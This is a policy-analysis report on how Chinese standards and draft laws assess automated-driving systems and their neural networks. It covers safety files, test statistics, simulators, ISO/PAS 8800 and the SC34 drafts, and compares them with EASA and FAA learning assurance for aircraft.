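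For all three types, the standard sets requirements for human-machine interaction, user manuals and training, to keep the driver supervising the car. Keeping the driver in that role depends heavily on driver monitoring. Carmakers commonly combine a sensor that detects whether the driver is holding the steering wheel with a camera that tracks the driver's eyes. Drivers have fooled wheel sensors by hanging weights on the rim. A camera can confirm that someone is facing the road, but not that they are paying attention. The designer also has to choose how long the car waits before warning the driver, and at 120 km/h a car travels 167 metres in five seconds. Eye-tracking software is often a trained network, in which case one learned component is used to reduce the risk from another's errors.

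Assessors check the system with track tests, road tests and a review of documents. On a track they can repeat the same scenario many times, such as a dummy pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. But they can't easily tell whether the car recognised the dummy as a pedestrian or just recognised that dummy, and a developer who knows the test can add pictures of the dummy to the training set. Road tests are harder for developers to prepare for, but assessors can't control which traffic situations arise.

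The standard also sets baseline requirements for data recording and for the manufacturer's safety processes. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes that allows courts to order manufacturers to hand over complete driver-assistance records when needed to establish the cause of a crash. If a vehicle defect and a driver's mistake together caused the harm, the victim may claim against both the driver and the producer or seller. A log would help the carmaker if it showed the driver ignoring two warnings, or the driver if it showed the camera losing the driver's face in low sun.

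The opinion also provides remedies for misleading statements about how automated a car is. In July, MIIT had already told major carmakers not to exaggerate automation and to assess the safety of driver assistance and automated driving more thoroughly.

### Automated driving: reviewing the manufacturer

GB 44721-2026, a mandatory standard, replaces a recommended standard with the same number. Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024) lists the older standard's scope as general requirements, the driving task, fallback when something goes wrong, and interaction with the user. The older standard covered the manufacturer's duties and the safety file in an appendix. IGARR's *China* (2026), a chapter-by-chapter comparison by a Brussels institute that follows vehicle rules, shows that the mandatory version made the manufacturer's duties a chapter and added one chapter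 on verifying those duties and another on verifying the safety file.

Webull's English version of MIIT's announcement lists three checks: a review of the company's ability to assure safety, an inspection of the safety file, and confirmatory tests.

The company review covers what MIIT calls safety policy, risk management, safety assurance and safety improvement. The manufacturer's processes must cover design, production and the period after the cars go on the road. Airlines have long run safety management systems under nearly the same four headings. For a carmaker, these areas raise practical questions, such as who has the authority to stop a software release and whether a test driver's report of a near miss reaches the engineers.

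The official guide to the 2023 pilot for Level 3 and 4 automated driving requires each participating company to have a dedicated design organisation, with specialists in areas including system architecture, safety design, simulation and vehicle testing. The company also needs full-time staff for functional safety, safety of the intended functionality, cybersecurity and data security, and software updates.

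Functional safety covers harm caused by faults, such as a camera losing power, while safety of the intended functionality covers harm that occurs without a fault, such as when a network mistakes a white lorry for sky. Nearly all of a learned component's mistakes fall into the second category, because the network carries out its computation correctly and still produces the wrong output.

The guide also requires a documented development process that includes reviews, verification and validation. The manufacturer must keep a database of who made the perception, decision and control systems in each vehicle model and how those systems perform. It must also understand the boundaries between these systems. This may be difficult for a carmaker that buys its driving software as a finished package, because the supplier may not want to explain how the perception network passes its results to the planner.

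A review like this can show that a company would probably notice a problem and deal with it, but not that the car is safe, because a company can have every team on the list and still build a system that misreads roadworks.

### The safety file

In the safety file, the manufacturer argues that this particular system is safe. The June 2026 draft required the file to be structured as claim, argument and evidence, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The manufacturer has to explain under what conditions the system achieves its stated capabilities, how it verified them, and how it reduces the risk if the system fails.

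A manufacturer seeking approval for a Level 3 expressway system might claim, among other things, that the car will not hit a stationary vehicle in its lane at up to 80 km/h, by day or night, in weather no worse than moderate rain. It would argue that the camera and the radar can each detect the vehicle in time, and that they fail for different reasons. Its evidence would be simulated approaches, track runs with one sensor switched off, and road data on how far away each sensor first detected stopped vehicles.

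An auditor should first examine the phrase "for different reasons". If each sensor misses one stopped vehicle in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both will miss the same vehicle once in a million. But if one camera miss in ten happens in conditions where the radar also fails, both will miss about one vehicle in 10,000, a hundred times as many. More runs with one sensor switched off would not reveal this, so the auditor has to ask for evidence about the two sensors failing together.

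The format exposes assumptions like this one, which test reports can hide. A known weakness is that the people who write a safety file already believe their system is safe and look for evidence that supports them. Auditors may have weeks to find a gap in work that took the developer years. The usefulness of this check will therefore depend on the auditors' skill and on how far they can press for data outside the file.

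### The confirmation tests

A third-party laboratory then tests the system by simulation under GB/T 47025, on a track under GB/T 41798 and on the road under GB/T 44719. Simulation can cover thousands of variations on one situation, track tests can include events too dangerous to stage in traffic, and road tests expose the system to unscripted behaviour.

The laboratory can't repeat all of the manufacturer's work, and it runs too few tests to prove a low failure rate. By the 3/n rule, 100 track runs without a failure support only a claim that the system fails in fewer than 3% of such runs, and a 3% failure rate is far too high for a car. The tests are more useful as a check on the safety file. If the file gives a detection distance of 150 metres for a stopped car at night and the laboratory measures 95 metres, the assessor has reason to doubt the rest of the file.

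The June draft required a Level 3 car to monitor whether the user was ready to take over and to warn them in good time. If the user did not respond, the car had to perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, which usually means slowing down and stopping. A Level 4 system had to manage the risk itself and was not allowed to rely on a remote operator to do the driving. TechNode lists remote assistance among the subjects of the final text, which became public around the start of September.

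"Minimum risk" is relative, because a car that avoids a crash by stopping in a live expressway lane at night may cause another. An assessor therefore has to look at where the car stops as well as whether it stops.

### Applying the driver benchmark

The standard also sets an overall level of safety. The system must perform "at least as safely as a competent, attentive human driver" and must not pose unreasonable risk to other road users, according to SESEC's English wording in *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026). MIIT's Chinese wording describes a qualified driver who is concentrating and actually driving.

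The crash statistics an assessor might start with include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. If such drivers caused half of all serious crashes while covering a tenth of the distance, the remaining drivers would have a crash rate of 0.5/0.9, or 56% of the average. A system that only matched the average would then fall well short of the benchmark. The real proportions are hard to find, because nobody records how many kilometres people drive attentively.

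Another method is to define a model driver and compare the system with it in one scenario at a time. UN Regulation No. 157, which SESEC (2026) lists among the texts the drafters consulted, contains a model of this kind. The model driver's stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate. Take a car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) when an obstacle comes into view 80 metres ahead. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² stops after 76 metres. A driver who takes a full second needs 83 metres and hits the obstacle at about 23 km/h. Most people would call both drivers attentive, yet a system that performed as well as the slower one would pass or fail depending on which of them the assessor had chosen as the model. The benchmark can't be applied in this way until somebody fixes the numbers.

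It is also unclear how far good performance in one situation can make up for bad performance in another. A computer does not get drowsy, so an automated car may cause far fewer rear-end crashes than people do. It may also drive into an overturned lorry that any awake person would have seen, and could still be safer overall than the attentive driver. An assessor could reject such a car under the condition about unreasonable risk, and the standard's separate requirements for different scenarios also support rejecting it. But someone still has to decide how many failures of this kind are reasonable.

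The government's five-year industry plan, which nine agencies issued on 10 September 2026, goes beyond this benchmark and sets a goal of making automated driving substantially safer than human driving.

### What 30 million kilometres would prove

Suppose the manufacturer wants to show by road testing alone that its system causes fewer than one serious event per 10 million km. The probability to rule out is p = 1/10,000,000 per kilometre. With 95% confidence and no failures,

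n ≈ 3/p = 30 million km.

One hundred test cars, each driving 300 km a day, would take 1,000 days to cover the required 30 million km. If they had one serious event during that time, the requirement would rise to about 47 million km.

The test would also reject many good systems. A system with one serious event per 20 million km is twice as safe as the target, but it would average 1.5 events over 30 million km. Its chance of having none is e⁻¹·⁵, or 22%, so it would fail almost four times out of five. A system ten times safer than the target would still fail about a quarter of the time.

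AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues more than 20,000 intelligent connected vehicle test licenses* (2026) puts testing across mainland China at more than 220 million km. One manufacturer would need about a seventh of that distance to support one claim about one system. For an event ten times rarer, at one per 100 million km, it would need 300 million km, more than the whole national figure. Carmakers also send out new software over the air, and strictly speaking the count of kilometres starts again whenever the developer retrains the network.

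A safety argument can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the manufacturer knows from road data that its cars meet a stopped vehicle in their lane once every 50,000 km, or 200 times in 10 million km. To keep serious events from this cause below one in 10 million km, the system has to fail in fewer than one encounter in 200. Under the same 3/n rule, the manufacturer could support that claim by staging 600 encounters without a failure.

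The 600 staged runs cover only stopped vehicles. If there were ten equally important hazards and each could use up only a tenth of the allowance, the manufacturer would need 6,000 clean runs for each. Staged runs can replace the 30 million km only if the road data correctly show how often cars meet each hazard, the staged encounters resemble real ones, and the list of hazards is complete. No number of test runs can establish that the list is complete. That depends on whether competent people searched for hazards systematically and kept searching after the cars went on sale. This is why GB 44721-2026 relies so heavily on the manufacturer's processes and safety argument, with tests to support them.

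### When a simulator counts as evidence

Few manufacturers will stage 6,000 encounters for each of ten hazards with real cars, so most of the runs will be simulated. The June draft required simulation results to be consistent with those from tests on real vehicles. This requirement has to be fairly strict if simulated runs are to replace real ones.

The manufacturer should run the same scenarios in the simulator and on the track, and compare how the car behaved as well as whether it passed, including when the system first detected the obstacle, when it began to brake and how hard it braked. If the simulated car stops 12 metres short of the obstacle and the real one stops 2 metres short, both have passed, but the simulated safety margin is 10 metres too large.

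Many simulators skip the camera network and give the planning software a ready-made list of objects with exact positions. This is fast and useful, but even perfect runs provide no evidence about perception. To test the network, the simulator has to generate images, and the network can react to artificial rain or headlight glare quite differently from how it reacts to the real thing. Generated images can be too easy or too hard. A manufacturer might check this by giving the network matched pairs of real and generated images and comparing which objects it misses in each.

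The 3/n rule also applies to the comparison between simulator and track. If the two agree on 300 matched runs out of 300, the simulator could still be wrong in almost 1% of runs. That is accurate enough for deciding which cases to try on the track, but not for supporting a claim that the car fails once in 100,000 encounters, because the simulator's errors could be a thousand times more common than the car's failures. The matched runs also cover only situations the manufacturer can stage, and it needs the simulator most for those it can't, such as a pile-up in fog. A simulator that reproduces braking on a dry track may be badly wrong about such a pile-up.

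### Learned models and training data

MIIT's announcement of GB 44721-2026 does not mention learned models or training data. No chapter or appendix in IGARR's comparison is about them, and TechNode does not list them among the final text's subjects. The standard may still contain a sentence on training data that the headings and summaries leave out, most likely in the appendix on the safety file. But anything close to CMDE's medical rules, which ask for sample numbers by disease, hospital and scanner, would probably have needed its own section.

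On the published evidence, the standard regulates the driving system as a whole. Internet Info Agency's account of the June draft lists the system's software and perception systems among the elements that type approval assesses, which is the closest published reference to the model itself. An assessor would therefore need to know which perception system the car has, but not necessarily how the developer trained it. A manufacturer may put evidence about its training data in the safety file, and a good auditor may ask for it, particularly if the safety argument depends on the camera network working at night. SC34's November drafts on AI in vehicles cover the model directly, but only as guidance.

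### The first Level 3 approvals

China approved its first Level 3 cars before it had a mandatory standard for them. In November 2023, MIIT and three other ministries opened a pilot for Level 3 and 4 vehicles that were ready for mass production. According to Duan Zhichao and colleagues (2023) at the law firm Han Kun, a carmaker applies jointly with the organisation that will use the cars. Once the vehicle has product approval, it may drive in a restricted area with a safety officer in the driver's seat. The user organisation's duties include monitoring the vehicles in real time, managing the safety officers and taking responsibility for accidents.

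*China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026) reports that two models received conditional approval in 2025. One, a Changan saloon, may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic on listed roads in Chongqing. The other, an Arcfox saloon made by BAIC, may drive itself at up to 80 km/h on listed roads in Beijing. Both must stay in a single lane.

These limits make the safety argument much easier. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 79 metres from 120 km/h, so at the lower speed the perception system can detect an obstacle much later and still leave room to stop. Expressways also have few pedestrians and no oncoming traffic, and a fixed list of roads lets the manufacturer test every kilometre its customers will use.

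The pilot can produce good evidence about how a Level 3 system drives, but much weaker evidence about how it hands over control to an ordinary driver. Taking over is difficult because the driver may have been doing something else for twenty minutes. A trained safety officer whose job is to watch the car will take over faster than a commuter who was answering messages.

Under the June draft, vehicle types that apply for approval from 1 July 2027 must comply with the new standard immediately. Types that already have approval, including the two models, must comply from 1 August 2028.

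### What the draft traffic law would add

The National People's Congress published a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law for comment on 28 August 2026. The draft deals mainly with what happens once the car is on the road, and nine of its 170 articles are about automated vehicles. It has had only a first reading, so the details may change.

Article 96 would require an automated vehicle to pass a traffic-rule compliance test, run by a qualified testing institution, when its maker applies for production approval or its importer applies for permission to import it. A draft mandatory standard setting out the content and methods for such a test went out for consultation on 3 September. The manufacturer would also have to ensure that the automated function can't be switched on outside its design conditions.

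Testing whether a car obeys traffic rules is difficult because the rules were written for human drivers. *Evaluation, Optimization, Verification of Traffic Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) translates the rules for freeway lane changes into metric temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and within what time. A rule that the indicator must have been on for three seconds before the car crosses the line translates easily. But China's current regulations also forbid lane changes that affect the normal driving of vehicles already in the other lane. A human examiner would use judgement to decide whether a lane change has affected the car behind if its driver briefly lifts off the accelerator, while a test standard needs a figure for how much braking is too much. Zang and colleagues warn that even rules written in formal notation may contain vague terms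 and lack the numbers they need.

Good drivers sometimes break a rule, for example by crossing a solid line to get round a broken-down bus. An automated car might fail the test for doing the same, even though waiting behind the bus could block the road. The standard will have to allow for such cases, or developers will train their systems to pass the test rather than to drive sensibly.

Under Article 97, if an automated car breaks a traffic rule while the function is active, the manufacturer or importer is responsible instead of the person in the driver's seat. A manufacturer that thinks the function had nothing to do with the violation has to prove it. This puts the burden on the party that has the data and knows the system. It also gives carmakers a reason to make their cars obey speed limits exactly, even where all the surrounding traffic is going faster.

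The article covers penalties for violations. Under the Supreme People's Court's opinion, compensation for crash victims still follows the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law. The draft would add compulsory insurance for automated vehicles, and Article 98 would let the police obtain a car's data after a crash. Automated cars must already have a recorder for such data under GB 44497-2024, a mandatory standard effective 1 January 2026.

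Article 101 would give the authorities power over systems that already have approval. The public security ministry and other departments would organise risk assessments of automated driving functions. If a system presented a road safety risk, the authorities could suspend or prohibit its use and require a recall. This power matters because the first strong evidence about a model's crash rate will come from customers' driving, after approval.

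Level 3 cars could produce difficult disputes under Article 97. Suppose the system asks the driver to take over before a construction zone, the driver does nothing, and the car stops in a lane where stopping is illegal. The function was active, so the manufacturer would be responsible for the violation unless it could show that the function was not involved. It would probably argue that the driver caused the violation by ignoring the request. The driver might reply that the warning came too late, or that the car's monitoring should have detected sooner that they had fallen asleep.

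## Assessing the learned model inside a vehicle

Under GB 44721-2026, assessors judge how the whole car drives. A car can pass even if its perception network has a weakness that no test run triggered. To find that weakness, an assessor has to examine the network itself, which is harder with newer designs.

### End-to-end networks

In a modular driving system, separate programs pass results to one another. One lists the objects it finds in the camera images, such as a pedestrian 40 metres ahead walking left. A second predicts how the objects will move, and a third plans a path. An end-to-end system goes from raw sensor input to a planned path and doesn't have to produce a list of objects. Its main attraction, according to *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), is that training adjusts perception and planning together. In June 2026, China's Ministry of Transport and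 four other ministries called for developing and testing end-to-end driving models, Yicai reported.

The list of objects was useful to assessors as well as to the planner. Suppose a pedestrian can appear in 12 combinations of lighting, clothing and weather, and the car has to handle 50 traffic situations. With a modular system, an assessor can test the detector in the 12 conditions and the planner in the 50 situations, for a total of 62 sets of tests. With an end-to-end system, the assessor sees only the path, and any condition might interact with any situation, so there are 600 combinations to cover. Testing the parts separately assumes that the detector affects the planner only through the contents of the list, which is never quite true, because a detector that reports a pedestrian half a second late also changes the plan. Even so, modular systems are much less work to check.

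The car's path also doesn't show why the car took it. If a car slows at a crossing where a dummy is standing, the network may have recognised the dummy, or it may have learned to slow for painted stripes. An assessor can check by repeating the run without the dummy. If the car slows just as much, the first run didn't show that it can detect pedestrians.

Some end-to-end networks output a list of objects, as a training aid or for the driver's screen. The list is limited evidence of how the vehicle will respond to those objects, because the part of the network that chooses the path may not use it. A pedestrian can therefore appear on the screen without affecting the path.

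People in the industry disagree about how far anyone needs to understand such a network. In an article by 吴 (2026), *AI 深度上车，产业准备好了吗？*, Wang Yu, executive vice-president of an association of Chinese productivity centres, considers a black box tolerable in the cabin but says that using one for motion control makes it impossible to argue that the vehicle is safe, and therefore to get it approved. Wang's position goes further than the published rules, since no chapter heading in GB 44721-2026 concerns explaining a network's decisions. 吴 reports a more modest consensus that people needn't understand each decision, but developers should systematically define and verify the model's decision boundaries and the ways it fails.

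### Faults, and hazards without a fault

Two recommended Chinese standards already cover the safety engineering around the model. GB/T 34590, adapted from ISO 26262, covers functional safety, and GB/T 43267, adapted from ISO 21448, covers safety of the intended functionality.

Under GB/T 34590, a developer lists the hazards that a malfunction could create and rates each one by how severe the injuries would be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters, and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. These ratings determine whether ordinary quality management is enough or the hazard is assigned a level from A to D, with D bringing the strictest requirements for design and testing.

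GB/T 43267 covers dangerous behaviour in a system that is working properly. The developer looks for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a wet road that reflects headlights, that could turn a limitation of the system into dangerous behaviour. The developer then tries to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. It can test the known ones directly but can only estimate how many unknown ones there are.

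A manager at Qianli Technology, which develops driving software with Geely, told 吴 that the industry can't apply functional safety standards directly to AI, because AI models are probabilistic and the traditional methods assume deterministic behaviour. This is true in a limited sense. A trained network with fixed weights will usually give the same output for the same input, but it is uncertain how often it will be right on untested inputs, and a standard built around faults gives a developer little help in estimating that.

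### From safety requirement to evidence in ISO/PAS 8800

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) addressed this gap in December 2024 with ISO/PAS 8800. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 to cover its functional insufficiencies, meaning cases where it works as built but not well enough. It sets out a chain of work:

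1. Vehicle-level engineers analyse the hazards, which is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, and assign a safety requirement to the AI system. The developer refines it by defining the range of inputs the model must handle and choosing metrics and thresholds for its output.
2. The developer derives requirements for the datasets, analyses how flaws in the data could affect safety, and then designs, builds, verifies, validates and maintains the datasets.
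3. It tests the AI component by itself, then as part of the larger system, using both virtual and physical tests.
4. It writes an assurance argument explaining why this evidence is enough, and evaluates the argument again periodically once the cars are in use.

The second step is the important addition, because under the two older standards a developer can work carefully on the car and still treat the training data as someone else's responsibility.

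ISO does not set the thresholds. It says AI has too many applications, and is changing too fast, for detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. Two carmakers could therefore both follow ISO/PAS 8800 while permitting miss rates that differ by a factor of ten. The specification also covers machine learning in general, without detailing particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO already lists it as due for revision. *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, a project entry from Germany's standards body, DIN, records that work on a companion report began in June 2026. Worked cases might at least show carmakers what a reasonable threshold looks like.

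It is unclear whether China is adopting ISO/PAS 8800. A Chinese version would not be surprising, since China adapted both of the standards that ISO/PAS 8800 extends. But 吴 mentions the ISO document only as something exporters have to deal with, and none of SC34's six November drafts has a matching title.

### SC34's own guidance

SC34 has started writing its own guidance. On 22 July 2026 it approved three documents in committee, which SESEC's *New National Guidelines Set Framework for Automotive AI and Electric Vehicles* (2026) describes as the first batch of formally approved projects on AI in vehicles. The first gives a method for assessing the capabilities of large models in vehicles. The second describes the architecture of an automotive AI platform, with workflows, capability requirements and benchmarks for design verification and testing. The third sets out principles for applying the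 technology, including safety, privacy and accountability. The documents cover much more than driving. The first, for example, would apply to a large model that only answers questions in the cabin.

The six drafts of 10 November relate more closely to driving safety. The plan numbers below come from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, and the descriptions follow the Chinese titles in 慧眼看车's *2026年11月汽车行业标准法规更新一览* (2026).

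| Plan number | Subject | What the title promises |
|---|---|---|
| 20262491-Z-339 | End-to-end models | General development guide |
| 20262492-Z-339 | Driving systems with an end-to-end architecture | Testing guide |
| 20262496-Z-339 | AI driving-automation systems | Technical requirements and test methods |
| 20262494-Z-339 | AI risk assessment and governance | General requirements |
| 20262495-Z-339 | AI data security | Technical requirements and test methods |
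| 20262493-Z-339 | AI information security | Technical requirements and test methods |

A limited search found these titles but none of the six texts, so it is unclear what the drafts specify about data, training, metrics and acceptance. Four of the titles contain the word "requirements", which is odd for voluntary documents. The drafters may expect the documents to change from recommended to mandatory later, as GB 44721 did, or they may have used the usual wording.

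The first thing to look for in the two guides to end-to-end systems is a way to tell whether a car slowed because it detected the pedestrian. In the draft on technical requirements, the first thing to look for is whether a model must meet its threshold in each important condition or only on average.

The two security drafts address a different problem. Information security covers attacks, such as someone slipping altered images into a training set, while data security protects data from leaks and misuse. A carmaker could do both perfectly and still have a training set with hardly any night scenes. Binding rules are also arriving faster for security. No mandatory standard published so far appears to require a carmaker to collect enough images of pedestrians at night, but according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, two mandatory standards on the security of vehicles' location and time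 data take effect in October 2027, and MIIT is consulting on a third for vehicle data generally.

### How a Chinese assessor might examine the model

*应用人工智能技术的自动驾驶系统安全测评方法研究* (Chen Zhen, Li Jingtai and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of what such an assessment could involve. It proposes a method that draws on a draft of ISO/PAS 8800. The paper isn't MIIT policy, but Li works at MIIT's centre for the equipment industry and is close to the approval process. The other three authors work at two Beijing companies.

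Chen Zhen and colleagues argue that listing scenarios and testing each one can't cover every situation a system with a learned model may reasonably meet, because its inputs are images and video rather than a few parameters. The manufacturer should therefore also show where its data came from, whether the labels are correct, and whether the datasets have gaps in coverage. It should test the AI component, the driving system and the vehicle in turn. The reviewer should consider how the roads where the car will drive differ from the model's training environment. They also recommend analysing cause and effect between the model's inputs and outputs. One way to do this would be to run the same scene with and without a pedestrian.

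If the AI system makes too many errors to meet its safety requirement, the method allows the developer to investigate and then adjust the requirement, a step that would need a safeguard. Relaxing the error limit on the camera network is sensible if the developer has added a second sensor that catches the misses, but dangerous if the developer does it just because the network can't meet the limit. Chen Zhen and colleagues require the AI system's targets to stay consistent with those of the larger system. This should rule out the dangerous case, but only if the assessor sees each version of the requirement and the reason for the change.

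### A detector that misses people at night

Suppose a car has to stop for pedestrians at speeds of up to 60 km/h. With half a second of delay and braking at 7 m/s², it needs 28 metres to stop, so the developer requires the detector to find pedestrians by 30 metres and allows it to miss 0.5% of them. The test set contains 10,000 encounters, 9,600 by day and 400 at night. The detector misses 10 people by day and 12 at night. Its overall miss rate is 0.22%, which is within the limit, but at night it misses 3%, six times the limit. This example illustrates a warning in 吴's article from Zhou Bin of MathWorks, an engineering software company, against looking only at average accuracy in the laboratory.

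Functional safety work under GB/T 34590 would examine the effects of faults such as a memory error that corrupts the camera image. It might lead the developer to add a second camera, but a second camera feeding the same network would miss the same people. The safety work would catch these missed detections only if a fault caused them, such as a program that wrongly darkened the night images before training.

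Under GB/T 43267, a competent team would list darkness as a triggering condition, because cameras are well known to detect less at night. It would then test the car in the dark, and could respond by limiting the car's speed at night or adding a sensor that doesn't need light. The standard would probably lead the team to this weakness, but it would be less likely to lead them to an unusual one, such as missing people who push bicycles under orange street lamps, unless somebody thought of it.

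Track tests of the whole car can fail to reveal a weak detector. If the detector misses 3% of pedestrians, the car has a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of passing a test of 20 night encounters without a miss. The laboratory might also do most of its runs in daylight. Beijing's draft local standard for track tests of passenger cars has a section on recognising pedestrians and other road users, but it puts the methods for testing at night and in bad weather in an informative annex, which normally adds no requirements.

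Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer would define the range of inputs and derive data requirements from it. If the definition separates night from day, the developer has to report the two miss rates separately, which reveals the 12 misses in 400 in data it already had. After fixing the network, the developer still has to test it. By the 3/n rule, it needs 600 independent night encounters without a miss to support a claim that the night miss rate is below 0.5%. Making the same claim separately for each of the 12 combinations of lighting, clothing and weather takes 7,200 independent encounters without a miss.

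ISO/PAS 8800 is therefore the only published layer that would expose this fault from the developer's own data and also set out the evidence needed to show that the repair worked. But a developer that never split its inputs by lighting could follow every step, report 0.22% and miss the fault. The SC34 drafts on technical requirements and on testing could close this loophole if they specified which conditions developers must report separately.

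The same check takes much more work with an end-to-end network. There is no detector output, so the assessor can't count misses on 400 stored images and has to let the system drive through each scene, then infer from its path whether it detected the pedestrian. If every scene also needs a run without the pedestrian, 600 encounters require 1,200 runs.

If the checks before sale miss a weakness, monitoring can still reveal it, possibly first in cars that drivers supervise. Qianli told 吴 that it uses one technical architecture for Levels 2, 3 and 4, and that the levels differ in who is responsible rather than in the model. When a Level 2 driver brakes for a person the network missed, that leaves a record of the miss. If the developer finds a cluster of these misses at night, it can retrain the network before selling a Level 3 version in which nobody is watching the road. A standards project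 that began on 6 November, listed by 慧眼看车, covers uploading operating data from cars with automated driving systems, though its title doesn't mention driver-assistance cars.

### The case for and against leaving it as guidance

The argument for guidance rather than mandatory rules is that nobody yet knows what to require. ISO is already revising a two-year-old document, and Chen Zhen and colleagues think it is too early to set acceptable levels of remaining risk for every AI system a car might use. A mandatory rule written for modular systems in 2023 might have required developers to report the accuracy of an object list, which many end-to-end systems no longer have. Wang Yu told Wu that standards that are too strict could suppress innovation, while standards that are too loose would let systemic risk build up.

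The objection is that guidance has the least effect on the companies that most need it. A carmaker with poor night data can save money and time by ignoring a GB/Z document, while one that already has good data loses little by following it. Regulators may not be able to correct this through inspection. 赵, 崔 and 刘 (2026), in a report supported by the carmaker Changan and the chip company Horizon, list lagging laws, regulators' limited means and the poor explainability of the algorithms among the obstacles to wider use of automated driving.

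Other rules may give the guidance some force. The enforcement campaign that four agencies began in August covers whether a carmaker's AI safety protections are adequate, and inspectors will need criteria for judging that. In October, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the same agencies proposed stronger requirements for safety assessments and development testing of innovative vehicle designs, including cars with automated driving. The proposal expressly covers how manufacturers validate software. A finished GB/Z would be the obvious source of criteria for both the campaign and the proposed requirements, but nothing published commits the agencies to using one.

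Uncertainty about the technology is a good reason not to set a miss rate in law, but it doesn't justify letting a carmaker report only a single average. A short mandatory clause could require the safety file to give separate results for day and night, and for other conditions within the operational design domain that are known to affect the sensors. The metrics and thresholds could stay in guidance, where SC34 can revise them quickly. The clause would also work for end-to-end systems, because a carmaker can report how often the car failed to slow for a pedestrian even if it can't tell what the network detected.

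## What EASA and the FAA ask of machine learning in aircraft

Europe's EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have begun to specify the evidence they want about the learned component itself, including how its developer collected the data and trained the model. EASA wrote general guidance first, while the FAA started with individual projects and plans to generalise from them. Their work is the obvious comparison for CAAC, whose general airworthiness rules don't mention machine learning.

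A visual landing guidance system, which helps a pilot find the runway, illustrates what each agency asks for. A camera in the aircraft's nose films the approach, and a neural network marks the four corners of the runway in each image. Conventional software uses the corners to calculate whether the aircraft is too high, too low or off to one side, and shows this to the pilot, who flies the landing. EASA studied neural networks for such safety-critical uses in two joint projects with the company Daedalean between 2020 and 2021. Its March 2024 concept paper includes visual landing guidance as one of its worked examples.

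### Two scales for one component

EASA grades AI by how the work is divided between the system and the person. EASA (2026), a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, describes four levels, which are unrelated to the driving levels used for cars. At Level 0, AI processes information with no link to a decision, for example by sorting landing videos after the flight. At Level 1, it assists a person, as the runway finder does. The runway finder would move to Level 2 if it steered the aircraft through the autopilot while the pilot supervised, and to Level 3 if it landed the aircraft with little or no human intervention.

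The harm a mistake could cause is graded separately, on the A to E scale that DO-178C uses for software, so the same network, with the same AI level, can need different assurance levels in different conditions. In clear daylight, a pilot can check the guidance against the runway outside, so an error might rate level C. In thick fog, the pilot has nothing to check it against, and guidance towards a false runway could destroy the aircraft, so an error rates level A.

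This second scale determines whether EASA will consider the application at all. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) reports that EASA will initially accept only models trained offline on examples labelled with the right answer (supervised learning), and none at assurance levels A or B. The developer of the runway finder would therefore have to leave out fog. The developer also can't argue for a lower level on the grounds that the network is only a small part of a larger system.

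### Learning assurance, step by step

Under learning assurance, the developer must show that it found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on new data. Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V, which runs down from aircraft requirements to individual parts and back up through testing. In their first project, EASA and Daedalean added a second V for data and training, making a W.

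The developer begins with the operational design domain. For the runway finder, this might be paved runways at least 1,000 metres long, in daylight, with visibility of at least 5 km, starting 3 km from the runway. The developer then sets a performance requirement, such as placing every runway corner within five pixels. If each pixel covers 0.02 degrees, it spans about a metre at 3 km, so the allowed error at that distance is about five metres.

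The data requirements follow from the operational design domain. The developer has to specify how complete, accurate and correctly labelled the data must be, and then check that the data meets those requirements. Runway images are easier to label than lung nodules, because surveyors have measured the runway's position and the aircraft records its own. But the clocks used to timestamp the images and the aircraft's position must agree. At 70 metres per second, an image stamped a tenth of a second late gets a label calculated for a point seven metres away. That error hardly matters at 3 km but matters a lot just before landing.

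The developer should also keep some runways entirely out of training, because a network tested on familiar runways may have memorised the buildings around them. If the network works on all 60 held-out runways, it could still fail at up to 5% of the runways where it is used, according to the 3/n rule, and filming the same 60 again would not lower that figure.

During training, the developer keeps records that link each version of the model to its data and training run. EASA requires developers to qualify their training tools only if they want to use the training process as evidence. It prefers them to rely on checks of the finished, frozen model. EASA proposes a similar principle for AI tools companies use in their own work. An AI tool that labels data might not need qualification if people independently checked every label, but it would if they checked only one in fifty.

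### Putting a number on generalisation

Under EASA's objective LM-04, the developer has to state a quantified bound on generalisation, meaning a limit on how much worse the network could perform on new data than on its training data.

Suppose the developer tests the finished network once on n independent images that it has never used before. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a margin ε for how far the true error rate could exceed the measured one:

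ε = √[ln(1/δ) / 2n]

Here δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.012. If the network misplaces the runway in 1% of the test images, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below 2.2%.

A developer might hope to get such a bound from the training images, and so avoid collecting a large test set. But training selects a network because it does well on those images, so the bound has to allow for every network that training could have selected. If there are H of them, the margin becomes

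ε = √[(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

A small network with a million weights of 8 bits each is one of 2⁸'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, so ln H is about 5.5 million. With 100,000 training images, ε is about 5.3. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is useless. Researchers have derived tighter bounds, but a developer will probably have to rely mainly on held-out tests.

Images from one landing approach are far from independent, as are scans from one patient. A camera taking ten images a second for a minute produces 600 that are nearly alike, so 10,000 test images could come from just 17 approaches.

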